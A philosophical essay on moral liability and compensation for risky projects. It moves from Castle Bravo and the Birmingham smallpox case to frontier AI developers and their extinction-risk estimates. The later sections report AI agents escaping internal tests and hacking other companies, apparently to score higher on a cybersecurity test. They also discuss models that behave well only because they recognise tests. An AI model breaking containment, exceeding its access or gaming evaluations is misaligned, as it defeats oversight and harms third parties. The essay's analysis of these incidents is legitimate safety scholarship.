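Philosophers disagree about what makes such ignorance blameworthy. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He has not kept up with the medical journals, so he doesn't know the treatment is dangerous. If he is to blame, it seems to be because he failed to read them earlier.

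Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman take this reasoning further, arguing that the doctor is to blame for not reading only if he knew at the time that he ought to read. If he didn't know that either, we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance, and so on. The search can end only where he knowingly did wrong. Rosen infers that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for a wrong done in ignorance.

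William FitzPatrick and George Sher deny that blame must always trace back to a knowing choice. FitzPatrick argues that people are to blame for their ignorance if it comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or self-indulgence, and if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. Sher argues that people can be responsible for failing to notice what they should have noticed if their own attitudes and habits of thought caused the failure.

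The shipowner is a good test of this dispute. If he knew he was stifling his doubts and that he shouldn't, both sides can blame him. But if he sincerely thought trusting in Providence was a virtue, Rosen and Zimmerman would have to excuse him unless they could find an earlier lapse. That is hard to accept when several hundred people have drowned and a carpenter could have inspected the hull, so FitzPatrick and Sher seem closer to the truth.

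Rosen and Zimmerman can blame Bedson more easily than one might expect. If he knew that the figures he gave the WHO were false, he presumably also knew that giving them was wrong, and doing so made it less likely that anyone would correct his view of the risks. In his defence, two inspections by the national advisory group had supported that view, while the shipowner had no such support. Bedson was to blame for misleading the WHO, and probably for increasing the work in a laboratory he knew was below its standards. It is less certain that he was to blame for Parker's death, since nobody knows whether an honest report would have prevented it.

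The planners of Bravo are harder to classify. Unlike the shipowner, they calculated where the fallout would go and added safety margins. But they took reassurance from Ivy Mike, much as he did from his ship's earlier voyages. Mike's missing debris might have been in the stratosphere or the sea, and they preferred the explanation that made evacuation unnecessary. FitzPatrick and Sher could blame them for that preference if it came from indifference or wishful thinking. Rosen would want evidence that somebody saw the weakness in the argument and knowingly ignored it. The decision about Ailuk is easier to classify, because the commanders knew roughly what dose the people they left there would receive.

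### Bazargan's proposal for barely responsible people

Suppose a laboratory head followed every rule, reported honestly and had good evidence that the work was safe. Ferzan would say this person is not liable at all, while McMahan might say the person is liable to be killed. Bazargan proposes multiplying the harm risked by the degree of responsibility, which gives an answer in between.

On Bazargan's scale, someone whose body the wind throws at a stranger has no responsibility, a fully culpable attacker has 100%, and a careful driver has perhaps 5% to 10%. Let death again count as 100 units of harm, with anything beyond the person's liability needing a lesser-evil justification. A leak for which the laboratory head is 5% responsible is about to kill one person upstairs, and a technician can stop it only by pushing the head aside, causing an injury of 20 units. The head is liable to

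0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

The technician has to justify the other 15 as the lesser evil, which is easy because the push prevents more than six times as much harm.

As with the bomb scientists, even a small share of responsibility can make the head liable to severe harm when many people are in danger. If the leak would kill 20 people, the head is liable to 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 units, which is death. Bazargan accepts this result for a careful driver whose load of volatile chemicals is about to explode near 20 people.

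It is harder to apply when there is one life on each side. If the technician could save the person upstairs only by killing the head, 95 units of the harm to the head would need a lesser-evil justification, and the death prevented is hardly a greater harm than that. Bazargan responds by discounting the harm to the head because the head, unlike the person upstairs, is at least partly responsible for the situation. If the discount is large enough, the killing is the lesser evil.

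An obvious objection is that this counts responsibility twice. The head's 5% has already produced 5 units of liability, and now it also makes the other 95 count for less. Bazargan replies that responsibility is relevant to two different questions. Whoever dies will suffer more than they are liable to. But if the person upstairs dies, they will also have a comparative complaint, because someone more responsible has escaped unharmed.

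The reply shows that the second use of responsibility is not a simple accounting error, but not that a 5% difference is enough to outweigh most of a life. Bazargan also gives no way to calculate the discount. In one-against-one cases, the formula limits what the head is liable to but does little to limit what others may do.

The limit still affects how many people one may kill to save another and whether one owes compensation. On McMahan's account, it is hard to explain why one may not kill ten careful drivers who each independently threaten the same pedestrian, if all ten are liable. On Bazargan's view, each killing infringes a right, and the infringements soon outweigh the pedestrian's life. Those who stop a barely responsible person also owe compensation for any harm beyond that person's liability, so the technician would owe the laboratory head something for the 15 units.

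### Liability to pay afterwards

Compensation is also a form of liability. Making people pay would normally wrong them, but they can lose their right against it. Compensation is meant to repair a harm that has already happened, so it is not defensive harm. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses it to argue that liability does not require blame. For example, it is permissible for an injured walker to break into an empty cabin to bandage a wound and call for help, but the walker should still pay for the broken window and the bandages.

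Bazargan uses the example to answer a common objection to holding careful people liable. Ferzan and David Rodin think it unfair that someone who has done everything morality requires should lose protection. Bazargan replies that making the walker pay may be unfair, but leaving the cabin's owner to bear the cost would be more unfair.

A supporter of the culpability account could accept this and still insist that liability to defensive harm requires blame. Bazargan considers that distinction arbitrary because paying compensation can also damage people's health, for example if they have to pay for a victim's operation and then can't afford their own. The distinction seems more reasonable than he allows. A court can take months to decide who should pay, and insurance can spread the cost, whereas someone defending themselves may have only seconds to decide, and a physical injury can't be divided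 among many people. Bazargan thinks such differences are reasons for caution in self-defence, not for making blame a condition of liability. But he claims only to have answered some arguments against blameless liability, not to have proved that it exists.

Bomb tests and smallpox research are good candidates for liability without fault. The law in many places treats transporting explosives and keeping venomous snakes this way. Whoever creates the risk pays for accidents, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Bazargan thinks careful drivers are exempt because nearly everybody benefits from driving. The people of Rongelap did not benefit comparably from Bravo. Frowe's view that people who take risks for their own ends should bear the resulting losses also supports liability in these cases.

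The American government paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, less than a year after the test, for losses from Bravo and other tests. It also gave Kuboyama's widow a million yen, then about $2,800. The islanders had asked the United Nations in April 1954 for an end to the tests or, failing that, for better precautions and compensation. The National Security Archive reports that islanders exposed to Bravo's fallout received nothing until the mid-1960s. Japan could put pressure on Washington that the islanders could not, and the delay is further evidence that Washington gave their claims less weight.

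The table compares the accounts. Its entries on defensive harm cover a hypothetical case in which someone discovered the danger just in time and could avert it only by injuring the person in charge.

| Account | Bravo's planners | Bedson | Compensation to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Liable if they were to blame for not evacuating the atolls | Probably liable, if his recklessness led to the leak | Can be due without blame |
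| Causal | Liable | Liable, unless Parker exposed herself | Due for the violation of a right |
| Responsibility | Liable | Liable, with the same exception | Due even from careful people |
| Bazargan's proposal | Liable in proportion to their responsibility | Liable in proportion to his responsibility | Due to victims, and to anyone whom defenders harm beyond their liability |
| Moral-status | Liable if their evidence did not justify the risk to the islanders | Liable if his evidence did not justify the risk to people nearby | Abnormally risky work needs a fair arrangement for sharing losses |

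Injuring even a liable person would usually have been unjustified, because it would not have been necessary to prevent the harm. Anyone who had foreseen the fallout could have asked the commander to delay the test, and the WHO or the Health and Safety Executive could have acted on an honest account of Bedson's work.

In Birmingham, compensation was also easier to settle than blame. Parker's husband received £25,000 in 1981, two years after the court acquitted the university. One would need to know how the virus reached Parker to decide whether Bedson's carelessness killed her, but knowing that the virus was the university's is nearly enough to decide that the university should pay for an accident with smallpox.

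## What frontier AI researchers believe and what each account says of them

Historians used inquiries and declassified files to work out what Henry Bedson and the planners of Castle Bravo believed. Many people who build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, have said publicly how dangerous they think it is while continuing to build it. Some put the chance of human extinction above one in ten, while others in the field think it negligible. Whether any of them is liable to defensive harm depends on these beliefs, the reasons for them, and facts about AI that nobody yet knows.

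### Researchers who think AI could kill everyone

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, researching how to train models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his accusation that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and helps to design its own successors. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

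Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

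A 10% chance of killing the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive gives an expected toll of 830 million. That probability is more than 30,000 times the three in a million that Compton reportedly accepted. But Compton's limit applied to one project, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers every AI developer for ten years. It does not show how much of the danger comes from Anthropic, let alone from any one employee. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so most of what he fears would come from systems that do not exist yet.

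Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon and more than a thousand other AI company employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

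The signatories disagreed with one another, as The Decoder pointed out, so a signature is weak evidence of how much danger a person sees. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, wrote, "I don't believe the pace of current AI capabilities development is yet dangerous", but wanted the option to slow down if it became so.

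Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics doubt the warnings are sincere and suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon's case is hard to explain that way, because he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. The evidence is weaker for those who stayed. In O'Callahan's *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), a Google engineer who signed says that every signatory he knows is sincere, but he is vouching for his own acquaintances. Employees who own shares also have a motive to convince themselves that the work is safe, so it is more striking when they say it is not.

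### Researchers who expect no such catastrophe

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the leading companies, considers complete extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he doubts that AI will improve itself explosively. Models already surpass people at mathematics and software engineering, but he thinks they remain weak at intuition and creativity, and that the human organisations that build them will limit how fast they improve. He believes Coxon is sincere. He also thinks life inside the companies distorts their employees' judgement, and that early success at predicting AI progress has made some of them too confident about what comes next.

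Axios draws the opposite conclusion from the employees' position, since they have seen models that nobody outside has. Both points have some merit, because working with an unreleased model gives good evidence of what it can do now but much weaker evidence of whether its successors will kill everyone. Lambert still thinks AI could cause lesser disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that the leading companies do not watch their models closely enough.

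Surveys suggest that most researchers fall somewhere between Lambert and Hubinger. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. A disaster of one specific kind cannot be more likely than a disaster of any kind, which is a reason not to treat the numbers as precise. AI Impacts found the same medians in a larger survey in 2023. Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and they sampled researchers who had published conference papers, many of whom had never worked at a leading company.

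### How they justify the work

Some researchers defend the work as safe enough, at least for now. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote in a comment on the petition that "the most likely outcomes are good", though he thought the risk of catastrophe high enough to justify preparing for it. The most detailed version of this defence is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models the company had that summer. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot hide dangerous abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain most of what remained. It also says it could be wrong if, for instance, models recognise tests more often than it thinks or their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

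Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, identified the weak point in any argument of this kind. He wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

A more common defence is that if careful people stopped, careless ones would carry on. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Others fear rival countries. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its rivals advanced.

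Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, feared this kind of reasoning. He compared a future arms race with China to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, he said, thought they might ignite the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway. That is unfair to the physicists, who had investigated the danger and concluded before the test that it was not real, but it does describe what Hubinger thinks AI developers may be doing.

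Whether careful people do any good by joining a race depends on how their joining affects it. Suppose that extinction is 10% likely if a careful company reaches superintelligence first and 20% likely if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that raises both risks by a third, the average returns to 20%, and the careful company has not reduced the risk. Nobody knows the real numbers. Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that the company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike complained when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By July 2026, he was working at Anthropic. His move fits the belief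 that it matters who builds AI, but it also shows how a worried researcher who leaves one company can strengthen another.

The third defence is that the benefits outweigh the risk. Many signatories mentioned benefits, but few used them to justify carrying on at the present level of danger. Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, has the potential for "both immense benefit and immense risk", and concluded that the world should take its time. The benefits would have to be extraordinary to outweigh a risk as large as Hubinger's. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an average of 830 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI ended all of those deaths, and waiting removed the danger completely, AI would have to arrive nearly 14 years sooner to save as many people as the risk would kill on average. This calculation also leaves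 out everyone who would have been born later, and most of the people at risk have not agreed to take that risk.

Pachocki has suggested that more powerful AI has a different kind of benefit, because people will need it to make later systems safe. Nolan reports that Pachocki nevertheless called the race towards self-improving AI risky and wanted voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company.

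### What the companies have checked

How carefully the companies have looked for danger matters on the accounts that consider a researcher's evidence or blameworthiness. Their recent record is mixed. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the public learned in July 2026 that models from both companies had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lambert notes that in some cases OpenAI did not discover the hacking for weeks.

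OpenAI then tightened its precautions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the break-in and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November, it was training its most advanced models without live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing the containment. It could also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

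OpenAI also wants to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it continues a frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. These measures are serious, but many came after the accident that showed why they were needed.

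Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows both diligence and its limits. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed some records, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. In all four cases, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet during a test in which it had been told it was offline. Anthropic published its mistake, unlike Bedson, who misled the World Health Organization, but it had taken months to notice that something had gone wrong in January.

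METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models are safe enough (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

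A second team, from METR, had much more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Employees therefore have independent support for believing that those models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but much less support for believing that the company would know when that changed.

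### Regulation, halts and compensation

The relevant defensive harms here are mainly regulation, enforced halts, lost work and compensation. None of the four accounts implies that anyone may attack AI researchers. Violence would be unnecessary while peaceful means are available, and a private attacker would have even less authority than Heisenberg's would-be assassin had.

Governments have already imposed some of these lesser harms. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. The government lifted them on 30 June, according to the Center's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of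 three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

Companies may also have to pay for harm already done. The November 2026 headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* mention lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A company might owe compensation even if it had been careful, as with a laboratory leak or a bomb test.

A government can regulate researchers without first showing that they are liable, just as it can require brakes on cars without showing that anyone is liable. Liability matters more when a halt destroys valuable work, because it helps settle whether the employees have a claim to compensation.

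The petition complicates this, because people can also give up a right by consenting. Signatories who asked for tools to slow AI development can hardly object to the existence of such tools, but they did not agree to every use of them. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, stressed in her comment that building the capacity to slow down was different from deciding to use it. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, but that is not consent from employees who never signed.

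If an executive told the public that a model might kill everyone, without believing it, he would resemble Ferzan's bluffer with the unloaded gun. Even though his warning was insincere, it could weaken his objection if a government believed him and paused the work.

### Three researchers and one dangerous model

McMahan, Ferzan, Thomson and Quong developed their accounts with attackers, drivers and homeowners in mind, so the accounts' implications for AI developers are inferences. Suppose a company is about to train a model that will escape its control and kill thousands of people, and only a regulator knows this. The regulator can halt the training, but that will destroy a year's work and cost the staff their bonuses.

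Three hypothetical employees have contributed to the project. Nadia designs training methods and thinks the work is safe. Owen does the same job but thinks the work is dangerous. He also thinks it is better for careful people to do it. Priya works only on safety. The table leaves out the dispute about whether people can be liable for threats they pose only indirectly.

| Account | Nadia | Owen | Priya |
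|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Liable if she is to blame for her belief | Liable if he is to blame for thinking the risk justified | Not liable, unless she culpably helps the project go ahead |
| Causal | Liable | Liable | Liable only if her work adds to the threat |
| Responsibility | Probably liable | Liable, unless a rival would have done far worse | Liable only if her work adds to the threat and she could have foreseen this |
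| Moral-status | Not liable if her evidence supported her belief | Not liable if his evidence supported a lesser-evil justification | Not liable if her evidence suggested that her work reduced the danger |

Nadia's sincerity protects her on the culpability account only if she is not to blame for her mistake, and that depends on what she believes. If she thinks extinction very unlikely, she disagrees with Hubinger but agrees with Lambert, and taking one side of a dispute among informed people is not in itself reckless. It would be harder to excuse her for thinking that a model could not escape from a test, because she has known since July 2026 that models have done so. She begins to resemble Clifford's shipowner if she has avoided reading about those incidents because they might make her job uncomfortable, but not if she read the reports, raised her concerns and received a reasonable answer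 from people with better information.

On the responsibility account, Nadia may be liable even if she has done all this. Like McMahan's careful driver, she may be engaged in a type of activity that carries a risk to others, and training frontier models now seems to be one by Burri's duties-of-care test. OpenAI itself thinks that no frontier training run should continue without structured safety documentation. Nadia may believe that these precautions are for public relations or for future models, but her belief doesn't settle whether her work requires them, just as a virologist's work requires airtight cabinets even if she thinks they are unnecessary.

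The moral-status account is more favourable to her. If her evidence suggested that the training endangered nobody, her justification for it did not depend on anyone's lacking rights, and she is not liable. If the evidence pointed to a serious risk, her sincere belief that the training was safe does not protect her from liability, because imposing such a risk requires a strong justification, and a belief that contradicts the evidence does not provide one.

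Owen can't claim to be unaware of the risk, so on the culpability account his liability depends on whether he has a justification or an excuse for taking it. He has a reasonable case if he has good grounds for thinking that his company is safer than its rivals and that its presence does not make them hurry, but a poor one if he has never asked whether these things are true. His salary and shares give him reason to check his argument more carefully than he would check someone else's, though they do not prove that he is rationalising.

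Owen has a much weaker defense under McMahan's version of the responsibility account, which requires his work to be justified by the actual facts. Suppose Owen was right that joining the race lowered the overall risk from 20% to 15%, but his company's model is now about to kill thousands of people. His work was the lesser evil only if a rival's model would have killed far more. If the rival's model would have killed the same number, his work prevented nothing, and if it would have been harmless, nobody who knew the facts could have justified his work. A gamble that was sensible beforehand therefore does little to protect him if it fails.

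On Quong's account, liability depends on the evidence Owen had, so a sensible gamble can protect him. Owen accepts that strangers have a right not to be killed and believes he is reducing the danger to them. But a lesser evil is justified only if it is necessary, so he must consider what else he could do with his skills, such as helping a regulator or campaigning for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no company could risk slowing down alone. If they are right, Owen's leaving might achieve little, though on most accounts a replaceable contributor can still be liable.

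Owen may not have noticed that his defence is an objection only to stopping his company while the others continue. If the regulator halts every company at once, no careless rival can take the lead, and the defence gives him no reason to resist. Someone who says "we build it only because others will" and then lobbies against a halt that would bind everyone is either relying on a different justification or being dishonest about this one.

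Priya's liability depends chiefly on the effects of her work, which are uncertain. If she finds dangerous behaviour and the company fixes it or delays a release, she is reducing the threat. Like a safety officer at a chemical plant, she is then no more liable than a bystander, even though she is on the payroll. But safety research can also help a company build more powerful models sooner. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow instructions better. If they are right, teaching a model to follow instructions is partly capability research, and Priya cannot assume from her job title that her work reduces the threat.

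Her intentions also matter if, as Bazargan holds, a person can be liable for taking part in a project without affecting it. The sleeping lookout in his example intended to help rob a bank. Priya may intend to help her company build superintelligence safely, or she may wish the company would stop and want only to limit the damage in the meantime. The lookout example supports her liability much better in the first case than in the second, but even in the first she is trying to remove what makes the project a threat.

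Nolan reports that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead. If Priya heard such an appeal, she could have good reason to act on it without being liable to anything. For example, she might conclude that her presence reassures the public more than her research protects it. She could also have good reason to stay if nobody else at the company would have caught the behaviour she caught. Neither she nor Coxon can observe what would have happened otherwise, and an outsider knows even less about what she has prevented.

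If Priya is not liable, the regulator has to count her losses separately. Halting the company would end her research along with Nadia's and Owen's, and other people might lose the protection Priya's research would have given them. A narrower order could stop the training run and let safety research on existing models continue. If the narrower order would avert the danger equally well, the regulator should choose it and compensate Priya for whatever she still loses.

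## Which judgments carry over to AI researchers and which do not

In akrolsmir's copy of the petition, Alex Zhao of OpenAI uses the Trinity test as a warning about racing. He fears that an arms race with China will lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks", as he thought the physicists had when they tested a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. A reply soon posted online objected that the physicists had already ruled out that danger by calculation. On this reading, Trinity is an example of how to handle a possible catastrophe, because the physicists took it seriously, made pessimistic assumptions, and continued only because their calculations still ruled it out.

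The reply is right about the danger, but it credits the physicists with a detailed calculation, LA-602, that dates from the year after the test. Before the test, they had only Bethe's estimates. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes the same mistake in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, but uses it against the physicists. He presents LA-602's closing call for further work as a doubt that the project had overridden, but nobody had written that sentence by July 1945. His parallel with AI is more accurate. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, said that the risks needed further research, and released the model.

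Others want AI companies to imitate the physicists. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that the safety campaigner Max Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quotes his view that companies should calculate "the Compton constant", his name for the probability that we will lose control of superintelligence. The name is a poor choice because Bethe thought Compton had made up his number.

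In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the analogy is often useful even where the two technologies differ, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. A moral verdict on the physicists, however, applies to AI researchers only if the two groups are alike in whatever the verdict depends on.

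### Changing one feature at a time

The best starting point is an altered case in which the physicists have the evidence of 1945 but the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, which the real bomb could not do. In this case, the physicist at the controls is liable on the causal account, probably liable on the responsibility account, and not liable on the culpability and moral-status accounts. The causal verdict stays the same under the changes below, because people are about to die in every version. The responsibility verdict becomes firmer once the danger is easy to foresee. The table shows how the changes affect the two verdicts of "not liable".

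| Change to the ignition case | By itself | Combined with a one-in-ten risk |
|---|---|---|
| Divided expert opinion replaces physical theory | Can make him liable on both accounts | Leaves room for honest dispute about the number |
| The risk rises from three in a million to one in ten | Makes him liable on both unless he has a justification or, on the culpability account, an excuse | Already included |
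| Years of work replace one test | No change | Gives him more chances to stop, and so to be at fault |
| Public warning replaces secrecy | No change | Weakens his excuse for silence |
| A private firm replaces the state | No change | Weakens his justification |
| A system that acts replaces a passive process | Can weaken his evidence of safety | Does not move his liability to the system |
| A real rival replaces a supposed one | No change | Strengthens his justification, within limits |

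Four of the changes matter only once the evidence has started to point to a serious risk. A physicist with excellent evidence that nobody is in danger has nothing to excuse, no matter who employs him or who he is racing.

### The evidence and the size of the risk

Bethe used a theory that other physicists could check. The main unknown was how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but the physicists could set an upper limit by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react. AI researchers have no such limit for their risk estimates. Tegmark's 90% depends on assumptions about systems that nobody has built, and informed people put the chance of extinction anywhere from negligible to above one in ten.

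Suppose the physicist at the controls had been in that position, with Bethe seeing no danger, Teller fearing a large one, and no calculation that could settle the matter. He would have evidence of a serious risk, so on the moral-status account he would be liable unless his evidence also supported a lesser-evil justification. On the culpability account, his reason for siding with Bethe would matter. If he sided with Bethe because that answer let him keep working, he would resemble Clifford's shipowner.

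A one-in-ten risk is about 33,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton reportedly set, so by that limit he would have called off the test.

Kent argues that if society is averse to risk, and many deaths are at least proportionally as bad as one, then a chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain deaths of the number of people it would kill on average. By that standard, a one-in-ten risk of extinction is at least as bad as a project certain to kill 830 million people. Häggström distrusts this kind of multiplication when the probability is tiny, because it starts to resemble Pascal's Wager, in which a minute chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything. That doubt might help Compton, but it does not help someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, since one in ten is not a tiny probability.

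Some people accept large risks openly. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that a chance of extinction below 2% would not be a good enough reason to halt AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Kent discusses a related argument about particle colliders, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks we already face. The best-understood natural risk is the impact of an asteroid 10 kilometres across, which has a probability of about one in 100 million a year. Hubinger's estimate for AI averages about 1% a year, a million times higher. Aaronson's argument therefore depends on man-made dangers such as nuclear war, whose probability is much harder to estimate, and on AI reducing them.

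### Chances to stop, public warnings and private money

Trinity was one irreversible act, whereas AI developers repeatedly decide whether to continue. Companies and governments have already used some of these chances to stop. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had capabilities like those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

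A worried researcher can therefore reasonably join while models are weak and plan to leave if they become dangerous, but she then has to keep asking whether that has happened. On the culpability account, a researcher who never asks is like the physicist who was still at Los Alamos in June 1945 and had not considered whether her reason for joining still applied. The time left to ask may also be getting shorter. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote in his comment on the petition that the models do more of the work every month.

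The wartime scientists had an excuse for silence because they could not legally tell the public what they were building, and General Groves blocked the petition they did write. AI employees can publish a warning in an afternoon, so they have less excuse for saying nothing. But voters and officials can then act on what they say, so there is even less need for anything harsher than regulation.

However, warning people about a risk is different from asking their permission to impose it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse, but the public has had no comparable chance to refuse AI. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop nearly all large projects. He would settle for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and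 voters understood it, but he saw no sign of either in 2025.

It would be perverse to treat AI researchers' public warnings as an invitation to use force against them. The physicists signalled no threat by preparing an experiment, whereas a researcher who says that the work may kill everyone gives people a reason to be afraid, and so might look like an attacker. But someone who describes a danger and asks the government to control it is behaving more like a person reporting a hazard than a person making a threat.

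*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, financed by some of the world's most powerful corporations. The original project cost 0.4% of American GDP and answered to an elected government at war. A physicist could reasonably think that this government was entitled to decide what risks Americans, though not the rest of the world, should run. A company has no such authority over anyone. Frowe's possible exception for people we appoint to carry out our moral duties is also hard to extend to a firm that appointed itself and seeks a profit. However, private ownership makes a project easier for outsiders to control. Courts can make a company pay damages and regulators can order it to stop, whereas an outsider could do little about a secret weapons project in 1945.

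### A system that acts

Unlike burning nitrogen, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had aims. According to Axios, they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

This difference affects the evidence that researchers can collect. A nitrogen nucleus reacts the same way whether or not anyone measures it, but a capable model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Häggström concludes that current safety tests are circular, because their results are trustworthy only if the model is not deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the testers need to find out. He also points out that testers must run a model before they know whether it is safe to run. He goes too far when he calls such tests useless, since they can still expose problems in models that deceive badly or not at all. But good test results become weaker evidence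 as models become more capable, so a researcher who relies on them has weaker grounds for believing in safety than Bethe had.

A system that acts also raises the question of who is responsible for what it does. An intervening agent is someone whose own choice comes between an earlier person's act and the harm. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife and the buyer murders someone with it, we normally hold the buyer responsible. A researcher whose AI attacked people might similarly say that the AI was an intervening agent and is responsible for the attack.

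That defence fails if the AI is not a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. The AI would then be like an escaped tiger. A tiger has no duties and cannot violate anyone's rights, so only the people who bred it, trained it and built its cage could have failed in a duty.

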